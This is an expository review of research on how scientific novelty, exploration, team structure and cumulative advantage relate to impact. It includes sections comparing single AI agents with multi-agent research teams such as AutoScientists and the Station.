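Scientists can also explore within a single paper, by drawing on sources that others rarely use together. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, measured this in 17.9 million papers. They took every pair of works in a paper's reference list and noted which two journals the works came from. They then counted how often that year's papers cited each pair of journals together, and compared the count with what chance would produce. To find the chance level, they shuffled the citations among papers many times, without changing how many citations each paper gave or received. The score for a pair of journals is

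z = (actual count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

If papers cite two journals together 30 times, and the shuffled networks average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, then z is −4 and the pair is atypical. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia*, a conventional pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, an atypical one.

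A paper with many references has many pairs, so Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper with two numbers. The median z-score measures how conventional its pairings are overall, and the 10th-percentile z-score measures how unusual its rarer pairings are. Most papers are very conventional. In the 1990s, half had a median above 99.5, and only 2.67% had a median below zero.

The team then sorted papers from 1990 to 2000 by whether the median was in the upper or lower half and whether the 10th percentile was below zero. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations after eight years.

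| Sources overall | Rarer pairings | Hit papers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional half | Atypical | 9.11 |
| More conventional half | Not atypical | 5.82 |
| Less conventional half | Atypical | 5.33 |
| Less conventional half | Not atypical | 2.05 |

Papers that added a few atypical pairings to a familiar base became highly cited at nearly twice the average rate, and this held across fields and decades. However, only 6.7% of papers had this mix, so they accounted for about an eighth of all highly cited papers. About half of the highly cited papers were conventional ones without atypical pairings, which made up 44% of all papers.

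The familiar base may help mainly because readers need it. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although his new calculus had helped him develop them. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds. If other authors do the same, conventional references help an idea spread but are little evidence of how the author found it. The base may also help because authors need deep knowledge of a field to see which unusual addition would be useful. We can't distinguish between these explanations using reference lists.

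### Surprise and expeditions

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, measured how well each combination could have been predicted from earlier work. This is a better test of novelty than comparing combinations with chance, since nobody expects scientists to combine sources at random. They used 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. Their model gives each keyword a popularity score and a probability of belonging to each field, and it rates a combination as likely if the keywords are popular and probably belong to the same field. A combination is surprising if its predicted probability was low. They did the same for the journals each paper cites, so every paper has one score for how surprising its content is and another for its context.

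A single keyword from another field can make a combination of keywords surprising. Suppose there are two fields, and three keywords each belong to field A with probability 0.9 and to field B with probability 0.1. The chance that all three belong to the same field is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 0.73. Replacing one of them with a keyword that belongs to B with probability 0.99 lowers the chance to 0.018. A paper can therefore be very surprising even when most of its parts are familiar, which fits the mix that Uzzi and colleagues found.

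Nearly half of the biomedical papers with the most surprising content and context were hits, which Shi and Evans define as the top 10% of their year. That is about five times the normal rate. Papers with surprising context alone were four times as likely to be hits, and those with surprising content alone were twice as likely. Nobel-winning papers also had surprising content, but their context was less surprising than average. Shi and Evans suggest this is because disciplines award the prizes and tend to undervalue work that crosses their boundaries.

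Shi and Evans also measured the distance between the fields in which scientists had published before and the journal that published their new paper. Papers with the greatest distance were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Shi and Evans call these projects expeditions, in which outsiders bring a surprising approach to a problem that the new audience already knows.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of surprise. The data include only papers that passed peer review, and if reviewers are harder on unfamiliar work, the surprising papers that get through will be unusually good. Shi and Evans expect that the link between surprise and impact depends on this scrutiny.

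### Why novel work gets recognition late

Even successful exploration can look like failure for years. In a 2017 study that Franzoni and Veugelers review, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan identified papers that were the first to cite a particular pair of journals together, and took into account how hard each pair was to combine. These novel papers received more citations on average than other papers, but they were more likely both to become highly cited and to receive few or no citations.

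The novel papers reached the top of the rankings late and appeared in journals with lower impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Their citations came from a wider range of fields, so specialists in the author's own field may have trouble seeing their value.

A committee that looks at a scientist's recent papers will therefore see most of the failures but not yet all of the successes. A system that learns which ideas are good from early citations would likewise learn to avoid some of the work that later turns out to matter most.

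### The price of exploring

Scientists might accept late rewards if they were large enough. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013 preprint, published in 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans tried to work out whether the rewards are that large. They built a network from 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, linking two chemicals if the same article mentions both. An article can repeat a known link, add a new link between known chemicals, or make a "jump" by introducing a chemical that is new to the network.

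Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new articles repeated known ones, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% were jumps, which involve a new chemical. These shares barely changed, even though untried links went from 22 times as numerous as known ones in 1983 to 188 times in 2008. Many untried links are surely worthless, but Foster and colleagues argue that scientists were still missing opportunities.

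Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for those with a new link and 12.90 for those with a jump. A project that fails to produce a publication gets none, so

expected citations = chance of publication × average citations if published

To match the expected reward of a repeat, a jump must have at least 65% (8.38/12.90) of the repeat's chance of publication. For a new link, the figure is 76%. If 80% of repeat projects led to a publication, at least 52% of jumps would need to do so. Foster and colleagues think risky projects are unlikely to succeed that often, and conclude that caution usually brings a higher expected reward. But they had no data on failed projects, so this conclusion rests on their judgement of the failure rate.

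Exploration makes more sense for a scientist who wants a breakthrough and doesn't mind poor results on average. In Shi and Evans's data, the most surprising papers were about five times as likely as others to be hits. At that rate, a scientist who cared only about hits would do better with surprising projects even if they had just a quarter of the usual chance of publication. Foster and colleagues found that the winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists. But this can't show that the risk was worth taking, because a list of prizewinners leaves out everyone who took the same risk and failed.

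Exploration can also take scientists away from what they know best. Franzoni and Veugelers report that Hill and colleagues (2025) found a "pivot penalty", meaning that the further researchers move from their previous work, the more steeply the impact of their new work falls. The penalty also seems to have grown over time. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of the working paper for The Unjournal, the reviewer praises the data but says the study explores the benefits of pivoting too little. The reviewer adds that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result, and questions the use of journals instead of fields.

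The pivot penalty is hard to reconcile with the success of expeditions. The two measures may capture different moves. On an expedition, scientists may take a method they know well to a new audience, whereas a pivot may mean giving up their expertise. Peer reviewers may also hold outsiders' papers to a higher standard, so that only the best expeditions appear in the data.

Other studies support the idea that expertise matters. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (2022) compared researchers with themselves at different times. When their specialisation was one standard deviation higher, the impact of their work was 25.7% higher. The advantage shrank as careers went on. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than others during their first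 12 years or so, but more than others later on. Early switching may be a result of low productivity rather than its cause, since some young scientists leave a topic because they are getting nowhere with it.

Lost expertise can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty appears before people have much expertise to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that PhD applicants who wanted to change discipline were at a disadvantage in admissions. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage, which suggests that evaluators were partly worried about fit. But students who did switch were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to achieve exceptional impact.

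### What would work better for science as a whole

A research strategy that protects a scientist's career may slow science down. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) modelled knowledge as a network that experiments gradually uncover. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), they used a supercomputer to test thousands of strategies for choosing the next experiment, and measured how many experiments each needed to uncover important knowledge.

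In a young field, cautious strategies work well because many experiments on the central molecules reveal something new. As the field matures, more of these experiments repeat what is already known. In the simulations, efficient strategies therefore took more risks over time and tested more distant connections. Real biomedical research instead concentrated more on well-studied molecules as fields aged. Discovery in the simulations also sped up when scientists published their failed experiments, since others could then avoid repeating them.

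The network came from published articles and patents, so it contains only connections that somebody eventually reported. The simulations can show that a different order of experiments would have found these connections sooner, but not how much risk would be best when searching for things nobody has found. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (2022) adds some evidence that habit narrows the search. Scientists connected only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and did so faster when the facts were already close together in the citation network. Some of the unused combinations may simply have led to negative results.

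An AI research agent has no career to protect, so it could follow a riskier strategy as a field matures if its funders accept the failures.

### Can funders induce exploration?

Existing grants often discourage risk. A 2025 study by Azoulay and Greenblatt, described by Franzoni and Veugelers, looked at the most common type of grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It found that renewal rates were between 4% and 9.5% lower when the first stage of a project showed more risk-taking. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After panel discussions, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same scores, against an average success rate of 21.4%. This may be because panels that seek agreement favour proposals that nobody objects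 to.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives longer grants than the National Institutes of Health, and it doesn't require preliminary results or expect early ones. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared the two funders in 2011. They measured the novelty of biomedical papers using the subject keywords that the National Library of Medicine assigns to them, based on how recently each keyword had come into use and how unusual the combinations were.

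The institute's researchers had more flops as well as more hits, which suggests that they took bigger risks. If the institute had merely chosen more able scientists, one would expect more hits and fewer flops. But it may choose people who are already bold. To isolate the effect of the grants, a funder could pick a group of equally bold applicants and decide by lottery who gets a long grant and who gets a short one.

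A 2025 study by Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, which Franzoni and Veugelers also review, comes closer to an answer. It compares how the novelty of researchers' work changed after the European Research Council, a large European Union funder, accepted or rejected their grant applications. For senior researchers, winning a grant made no significant difference. Among early-career researchers, winners' work became more novel relative to rejected applicants' work, but partly because the rejected applicants cut back on novel research. For example, if novel papers remain 10% of winners' output but fall from 10% to 7% of rejected applicants' output, the comparison shows a gain of three percentage points even though winners explore no more than before.

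Secure funding may therefore do more to protect exploration than to create it. This fits research on tenure, which finds that scholars depart more from their earlier work once they have a permanent post. Attitudes to risk also seem to form early. Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström found in 2025 that supervisors pass their attitudes on to PhD students, who keep them for ten years after training, even when they change employer and topic. A longer grant may do little to encourage exploration in a scientist who has already learned to be cautious.

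### Ranging, noticing and committing

To benefit from exploration, a scientist has to explore widely, notice a promising find and then commit to it. In the example of the 20 papers, a scientist who does all three can expect a total of 129, compared with 38 for one who doesn't explore widely or doesn't commit.

A scientist may overlook some rich topics or mistake some poor topics for rich ones. One who recognises a rich topic only half the time, and otherwise moves on, can expect about 96. One who recognises every rich topic, but also mistakes one poor topic in ten for a rich one and never leaves it, can expect about 95. The false alarms lower the result this much because poor topics are nine times as common as rich ones, so nearly half the topics the second scientist commits to are poor.

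Real scientists get little help from citations in making this judgement, because novel work is cited late. An AI research agent could explore more easily if each attempt took few resources, but only if its ideas differed from one another. Its mistakes about which results are promising would do the most harm if it also failed to change course, because it would then spend the rest of its budget on a false lead.

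## Which teams produce breakthroughs?

Few scientists now work alone. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Papers by teams also drew more citations. By the end of the period, a team's paper in these fields was 6.3 times as likely as a solo author's to reach 1,000 citations. Jones argues that teams have grown because each scientist can master a smaller share of knowledge as it accumulates, so a hard problem needs several specialists.

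These figures compare papers, and a team uses more people for each paper. If ten scientists write one paper together, they give up the ten papers they could have written separately. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation on repeated attempts, the best of those ten would typically be worth 4.5 times as much as a typical solo paper, so the joint paper would have to be worth that much to match it. The actual requirement is lower, because most scientists divide their time among several papers.

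### Does disruption fall as teams grow?

Small and large teams may also do different kinds of work. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu, Wang and Evans tested this with the disruption index, which is high when later authors cite a work without citing its sources. Their preprint covers more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The 2019 *Nature* version covers 65 million, according to a summary in *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

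In the preprint, disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one member to fifty, by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a hit paper (top 5% by citations), but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. Ten-person teams were 50% more likely to write a hit, but very unlikely to write a highly disruptive paper.

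Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two physics papers that have similar citation counts. Three authors proposed self-organised criticality, a theory of how systems such as sandpiles bring themselves to the edge of an avalanche, and later papers mostly cited their work on its own. Seven authors used sodium gas to produce a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted decades earlier. Their paper helped Wolfgang Ketterle win a Nobel Prize, and later papers nearly always cited it together with the earlier work it built on.

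To test whether small teams simply attract bolder people, Wu and colleagues compared each author's papers with one another and accounted for their topics. Nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained. But when a scientist joins a larger team, the type of project and the length of the reference list often change too.

Larger teams write longer reference lists, which lower a paper's disruption score. Petersen and colleagues therefore compared each paper with others from the same journal and year, and controlled for its references and citations. Disruption then rose slightly with team size among papers with three or more co-authors. The gap between teams of two and teams of 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations. Petersen and colleagues also object that the earlier study mostly reported percentiles. Scores cluster so closely around zero that a tiny change can move a paper past a large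 share of the literature.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, first reproduced the decline in disruption with team size in 47 million papers. They then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until these had as few as solo authors' papers. After this, disruption rose with team size.

But the deletion may overcorrect. Suppose a solo paper lists 10 sources and a team's paper lists 30, and half the people who cite either paper also cite its most important source. Deleting 20 of the team's references at random removes the important one two times out of three. When that happens, everyone who cited both the team's paper and that source appears to have cited only the paper, which makes it look more disruptive. The solo paper keeps all its references, so its score doesn't change. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which sources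 remain, and treat the exercise as a way to diagnose problems with the index.

Their main evidence is a new index that applies the standard index's formula to one reference at a time and averages the results, so a longer reference list doesn't automatically lower the score. The average score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index is also far better at separating prizewinning and milestone papers from ordinary ones. Its AUC on six lists is between 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.26 to 0.79 for the standard index. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing.

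But papers also score higher on the new index simply because they are cited more. Suppose a paper has ten citations, none from papers that also cite one of its sources, and 100 other papers cite that source. The paper's score for that source is 10/110, or 0.09. With 1,000 such citations, the score would be 1,000/1,100, or 0.91, although the paper displaced the source equally completely in both cases. Prizewinning papers and large teams' papers both attract many citations, so the new result may partly repeat the citation advantage that Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi had already found.

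Huang and Xie also report that Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades. A few huge collaborations can greatly raise such an average, since one paper with 1,000 authors among 500 papers would increase it by about two.

The small-team advantage on the standard index is thus largely a product of reference lists, but the evidence that large teams are more disruptive is also weak. The original study's strongest remaining findings don't depend on the index. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and their own work took longer to gain recognition. Teams of one or two scored four times as high on a measure of delayed recognition as teams of ten. Successful work by small teams also tended to become the basis for later work by large ones. These findings fit a division of labour in which small teams more often explore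 neglected ideas and large teams develop promising ones.

Funding small teams may not be enough to preserve this division. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged government funding, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers prefer cautious proposals, or that funding commits a small team to a fixed plan. Another possibility is that unfunded solo papers include more essays and comments, which score as more disruptive because they list few references.

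### Who takes part in conceiving the work?

Two teams of the same size can work very differently. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 reports by scientists of their own work on a paper. The tasks fell into two roles, leading (directing and presenting the research) and supporting (collecting data, analysing and discussing). A team's flatness is the share of its members who lead. A ten-person team with two leaders scores 0.2, and one with eight scores 0.8.

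Xu and colleagues trained a model to estimate this share for 16.4 million papers that don't list roles. Flat teams produced more novel and more disruptive work. Hierarchical teams received more citations at first but had less influence in the long run. The pattern held when the same person worked in flat and hierarchical teams of the same size. One explanation is that flat teams combine several people's ideas, while hierarchical teams carry out the ideas of one or two.

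Teams may also run out of new ideas to combine. In *Fresh teams are associated with original and multidisciplinary research* (2021), Zeng, Fan and colleagues measured a team's freshness as the fraction of its members who had never worked with any of the others. If two members of a five-person team have written a paper together and the other three are new to everyone, the team's freshness is 0.6. Fresher teams produced work that had higher disruption scores and influenced more disciplines, and the link was stronger in larger teams. New members mattered more than new pairings among existing ones, which suggests that the benefit comes from what newcomers know or have tried.

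Part of this link may come from citation habits. An established team usually builds on its own earlier papers, and later papers in that line of work cite the old and new ones together, which lowers the new paper's score. A fresh team has no earlier joint papers for others to cite. The direction of causation is also unclear, since a scientist with an unusual idea may have to look for new collaborators.

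In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) studied 20 million papers and 4 million patents from the past half-century and found that teams spread over several cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one city. Contribution statements suggest this is because colleagues in the same city were more likely to conceive the idea and design the study together, while distant colleagues mostly shared late, technical tasks.

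Petersen and colleagues point out that the outcome here is whether the score is above or below zero, which avoids the direct effect of longer reference lists. But self-citation can still push the score below zero, and large teams cite themselves more and are more likely to be spread out. They also consider the controls in one robustness check crude, because these only separated papers from before and after 2000, and solo from joint work. The evidence on who does which task is more persuasive than the estimated size of the effect, because it doesn't rely on the index.

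### When the members are copies

Many of the reasons human teams behave as they do don't apply to AI agents. Copies of a model don't compete for authorship or protect a reputation, and a team can replace them without social friction. Copies in different data centres can still exchange everything they write. A flat team of agents is also easy to set up, since a designer only has to let every agent propose research directions.

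Human specialists work together because each knows things the others don't. Copies of one AI model start with the same knowledge, so a second copy adds no expertise, but it can read different papers and follow a different line of experiments. Over a long project, the copies' records and notes diverge, and each copy becomes somewhat specialized.

Similar knowledge also means similar mistakes. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, the average of n members' judgements is only as accurate as the average of

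n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For nine members and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 9/5, or 1.8. Adding more members can never raise it above 2. With a correlation of 0.1, nine members are worth five independent ones. Mixing models from different companies should help, but only as far as their errors really differ.

Coordination still takes extra work. An agent working alone can see its whole history, while members of a team have to compress what they know into messages and read each other's. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) found that this made teams do between 58% and 515% more work than a single agent.

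### One agent or several?

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the members worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work, and in the third, the members discussed it among themselves. The fourth had both a coordinator and discussion. Every system had the same tools and instructions, and the members of a team had to split the number of steps that a single agent could take. The study covered six kinds of task and nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

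| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best team design | Change with the worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

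The best team of agents raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents in relative terms. Teams did well in finance because agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations separately, and a coordinator could then combine the results. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short chain of steps that depend on each other. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

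Teams whose members worked separately did worst of the four kinds on five of the six tasks. Independent attempts may still be useful, because the program that combined the members' answers didn't compare them or pick the best.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents starts to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold is rough because it comes from six kinds of task, and the office tasks are already an exception. Some of the effect is arithmetic, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has little room to improve. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), which tests such scaling rules on tasks that involve a user, also argues that designers of teams should have to show that the extra agents help.

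None of the six kinds of task is scientific research, which includes both work that agents can easily divide, such as running different experiments, and long arguments that they can't. The models are also more than a year old. More importantly, the study holds computation fixed. Where experiments are scarcer than computation, it may be worth using more computation to decide which experiments to run.

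### Teams that organise themselves

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) made this second comparison. Its team has nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no central planner. Three agents propose experiments and six carry them out. The agents criticise each other's proposals on a shared forum, form groups around promising directions, and record failures so that no agent repeats them. When a group stops making progress, they discuss how to reorganise.

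Gao and colleagues compared the team with Autoresearch, a single agent that changes a program, runs it and keeps the change if the result improves. Both systems used the same model and experimental resources, although the team used more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. On one task, improving the training of a small language model, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took the single agent 65.

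In a second test, the team and the single agent both started from a version that the team had already improved. The team made seven further improvements in 93 experiments, although one was a recalibration of the starting score to allow for noise. The single agent made none in 100. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values and never proposed the change that gave the team its first success. Nine copies of one model can therefore search more widely than a single copy, at least if they share information about what they are trying.

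The team's advantage was less certain on other tasks. Across 24 biomedical tasks, the team scored at the 74th percentile of human entries on average, compared with the 66th for Autoresearch, but the standard errors are six to seven points. The evidence is firmer for a protein task that each system attempted three times. Predictions from the team's methods had an average correlation of 0.838 with the measurements, compared with 0.809 for the single agent, and results varied little between runs.

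Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see which mattered. On the language-model task, nine agents that couldn't see each other's work still achieved nearly three quarters of the full team's improvement. A team with groups fixed in advance did no better than these isolated agents. On a task about communication between cells, isolation did much more damage, lowering the score from 0.924 to 0.435.

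The third task was to predict whether a drug will block a channel in heart cells. The isolated agents nearly matched the full team, and they beat versions of the team that lacked only mutual criticism or only the freedom to reorganise. Either some of these differences are noise, or a badly organised team can do worse than agents working alone.

A smaller study, *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), points to a similar trade-off. It compared a single agent, a group working in parallel, and a relay of three expert agents that edited the same code in turn. The parallel group improved fastest at first. The relay crashed more often but was better suited to deep changes when it had more time. Part of the parallel group's early lead came from running more experiments, since it could test up to four candidates per round while the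 single agent could test only one.

### Different models in one community

*The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) introduced a simulated research community of the same name, which mixes models from several companies. Its agents choose their own questions, run experiments and publish papers for the others to read, and no central system assigns the work. Chung, Du and a colleague later used it for mathematics in *Autonomous mathematical discovery in an open-world multi-agent environment* (2026), giving the agents 12 problems that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, had already worked on, and two further case studies. The agents obtained new results on five problems. They also had regular holidays, when they put their work aside and received random prompts to encourage open-ended thought.

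The comparison here was with the published literature, so it shows that agents from different model families can produce new mathematics without a coordinator, but not whether one agent with the same computing budget would have done as well. The same applies to *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026), in which agents on an open platform worked on the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, they found an arrangement of 594 spheres, and agents that built on it reached 604.

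Both cases had a clear verifier. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested the Station without one. Du and Chung gave the agents the research questions from three recent machine learning papers, withheld the findings and counted how many the agents rediscovered. The Station's six agents, which used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, recovered 62.7% of the findings. OpenAI's Codex system, in which one agent delegates to others, recovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2, which searches under central control, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%. All the systems had the same total time for experiments.

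The gap is large, but its cause is hard to identify because the comparison changes the mix of models, the control structure and the working environment at once, and no Station was made up of copies of one model. Chung also co-authored one of the three papers, on how a game-playing agent plans ahead. The Station did best on that paper's task, though it also led clearly on the other two.

Du and Chung also added two features to make agents persist with a question. A supervisor required each agent to commit to a direction it chose for a set period, and all agents regularly had to reconsider whether their work was worth continuing. On the planning task, removing both features reduced the share of findings recovered from 75.8% to 57.9% and shortened the average project. This result resembles the pattern in human hot streaks, where scientists explore before the streak and focus during it. Even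 without the two features, the Station did far better than the other systems on this task, so the features explain only part of its lead.

The agents were persistent but didn't have good judgement. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them one or two points out of five. The author thought they focused too much on minor details. Du and Chung found that agents often chose questions that were easier to investigate, and struggled to build deeper explanations on their early results.

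### From teams to populations

Cheap agents make much larger groups possible. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a population of about ten thousand agents with its own laboratories, grants and conferences. A few hundred lead investigators compete for computing time, and each directs a group of about 100 agents. Some investigators favour risky work, some extend earlier results, and others try to refute them. The agents share results at periodic conferences, because communities that share everything immediately tend to settle on an answer too early.

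The first call for proposals was limited to ways of improving language model training. The laboratories read the literature, and their work converged on one technique, building a large model from a smaller trained one. One laboratory reported that this reached the same quality with about 30% less computation, but others that tested the claim did not all agree. Converging may have been sensible if the technique was the most promising one available, but it may also have happened because thousands of similar agents read the same papers. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the society with a central planner or an unorganised crowd using the same computing power.

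## Does early success cause later success?

Human scientists converge on the same work too, partly because they look at what others have already rewarded. They read highly cited papers, and grant committees favour applicants who have won before. A small early success could therefore bring the attention and resources that lead to larger ones, even if the work was no better than its rivals. Researchers call this process cumulative advantage.

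In 1968 Robert Merton described how success in science can lead to more success. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. He argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for work of the same quality. The credit then attracts money and good students, which help the famous scientists do better work. Prizes widen the gap because they separate winners from people of nearly the same ability. The French Academy has 40 seats, and Merton pointed out that whoever deserved a 41st seat may have been as good as the members but never had their standing.

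Derek de Solla Price modeled the idea mathematically in 1976. In his model, each success raises the chance of another, but a lack of success doesn't lower it.

### How two equal papers drift apart

An urn can show how this works. Suppose it contains one red ball and one blue ball, which stand for two equally good papers with one citation each. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, which represents a new citation. If there are a red balls and b blue ones, the chance that the red paper gets the next citation is

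P(red) = a / (a + b)

If the first ball drawn is red, red then outnumbers the other color two to one and has a two-thirds chance of being drawn next. By the time the urn holds 100 balls, every split from 1 to 99 through 99 to 1 is equally likely. On average, the more-cited paper has about 75 citations and the other about 25. If a fair coin toss decided each new citation instead, the average split would be about 54 to 46, and a split of 75 to 25 would come up less than once in a million trials.

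The first draw moves red's share by 17 percentage points and the last by less than one, so the shares settle and the result looks like a lasting difference in quality.

Differences in quality still matter. Suppose the red paper is better, so each red ball is 25% more likely to be drawn than each blue ball. The blue paper will reach 50 citations first about 28% of the time, compared with 14% if earlier citations had no influence on later ones.

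Citation counts alone can't show how much early success causes later success in science. A few papers and people receive most of the recognition, but that would also happen if they were much better than the rest. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare papers or people of equal quality whose early success differed.

### Eight versions of the same market

Nobody can rerun history to see how the same papers would fare. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by studying music. They built a website where 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song.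 The researchers randomly assigned these visitors to one of eight "worlds", each with its own download counts.

A song's popularity among visitors who saw no download counts was the measure of its quality. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among those visitors, and the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

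*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the true popularity ranking so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. Over time, most songs' actual popularity came to match the false ranking, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

Teenagers lose nothing by downloading a bad song, but a scientist who builds on a bad paper can lose months of work. So we would expect scientists to rely less on popularity when they can check a result themselves than when they can't.

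### Does a prize change how scientists treat old papers?

Becoming a Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigator raises a scientist's standing, but it can't improve papers the scientist has already published. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, used this to isolate the effect of prestige. They took papers that 424 investigators had written before their appointment and looked for a twin of each among papers by winners of early-career prizes. Twins had to come from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and nearly the same citation record up to the appointment. They found twins for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

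On average, appointment brought only a small, short-lived rise in citations. The exception was papers from the year before the appointment, which received 24 more citations over the next ten years than their twins, which averaged 68. That difference would move a typical paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. But these papers are also the hardest to match, because they had little time to collect citations before the appointment. The selection committee may have seen promise in them that their citations didn't yet show.

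Prestige mattered most for papers that readers would have had trouble judging for themselves. Among papers from that last year, the gain was about twice as large in less prominent journals, and it was concentrated in papers that covered newer subjects or drew on distant fields. Younger and less eminent scientists also gained more. Potential breakthroughs tend to be novel and hard to judge, so cumulative advantage may matter more for them than the small average effect suggests.

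A 2011 study by Simcoe and Waguespack, which Azoulay and colleagues describe, comes closer to an experiment. An organisation that sets internet standards sometimes shortened the author lists on new proposals to "et al.", which hid some names more or less at random. Proposals lost more downloads when the hidden name was well known than when it was obscure.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Grants may compound more than citations do, because reviewers often judge the applicant as well as the project. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied recent PhDs who applied for a Dutch early-career grant of €250,000. The funder ranks applicants and funds those above a cutoff, so the study could use regression discontinuity.

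| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers. The early grant also led to better jobs, but the winners had not published more papers or attracted more citations.

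Part of the gap arose because narrow losers were 19 percentage points less likely than narrow winners to apply for a mid-career grant. Among those who applied, about 44% of narrow winners succeeded, compared with 25% of narrow losers. At those success rates, the difference in applications accounts for between five and eight points of the 16-point gap in grants. The rest could come from reviewers being impressed by the first grant, or from winners having more time to write a good proposal.

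The Dutch programme may be an extreme case. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. They found that 20% of narrow winners later won another grant, compared with 18% of narrow losers. Winners did better mainly because they applied more often, and reviewers did not consistently give them higher scores.

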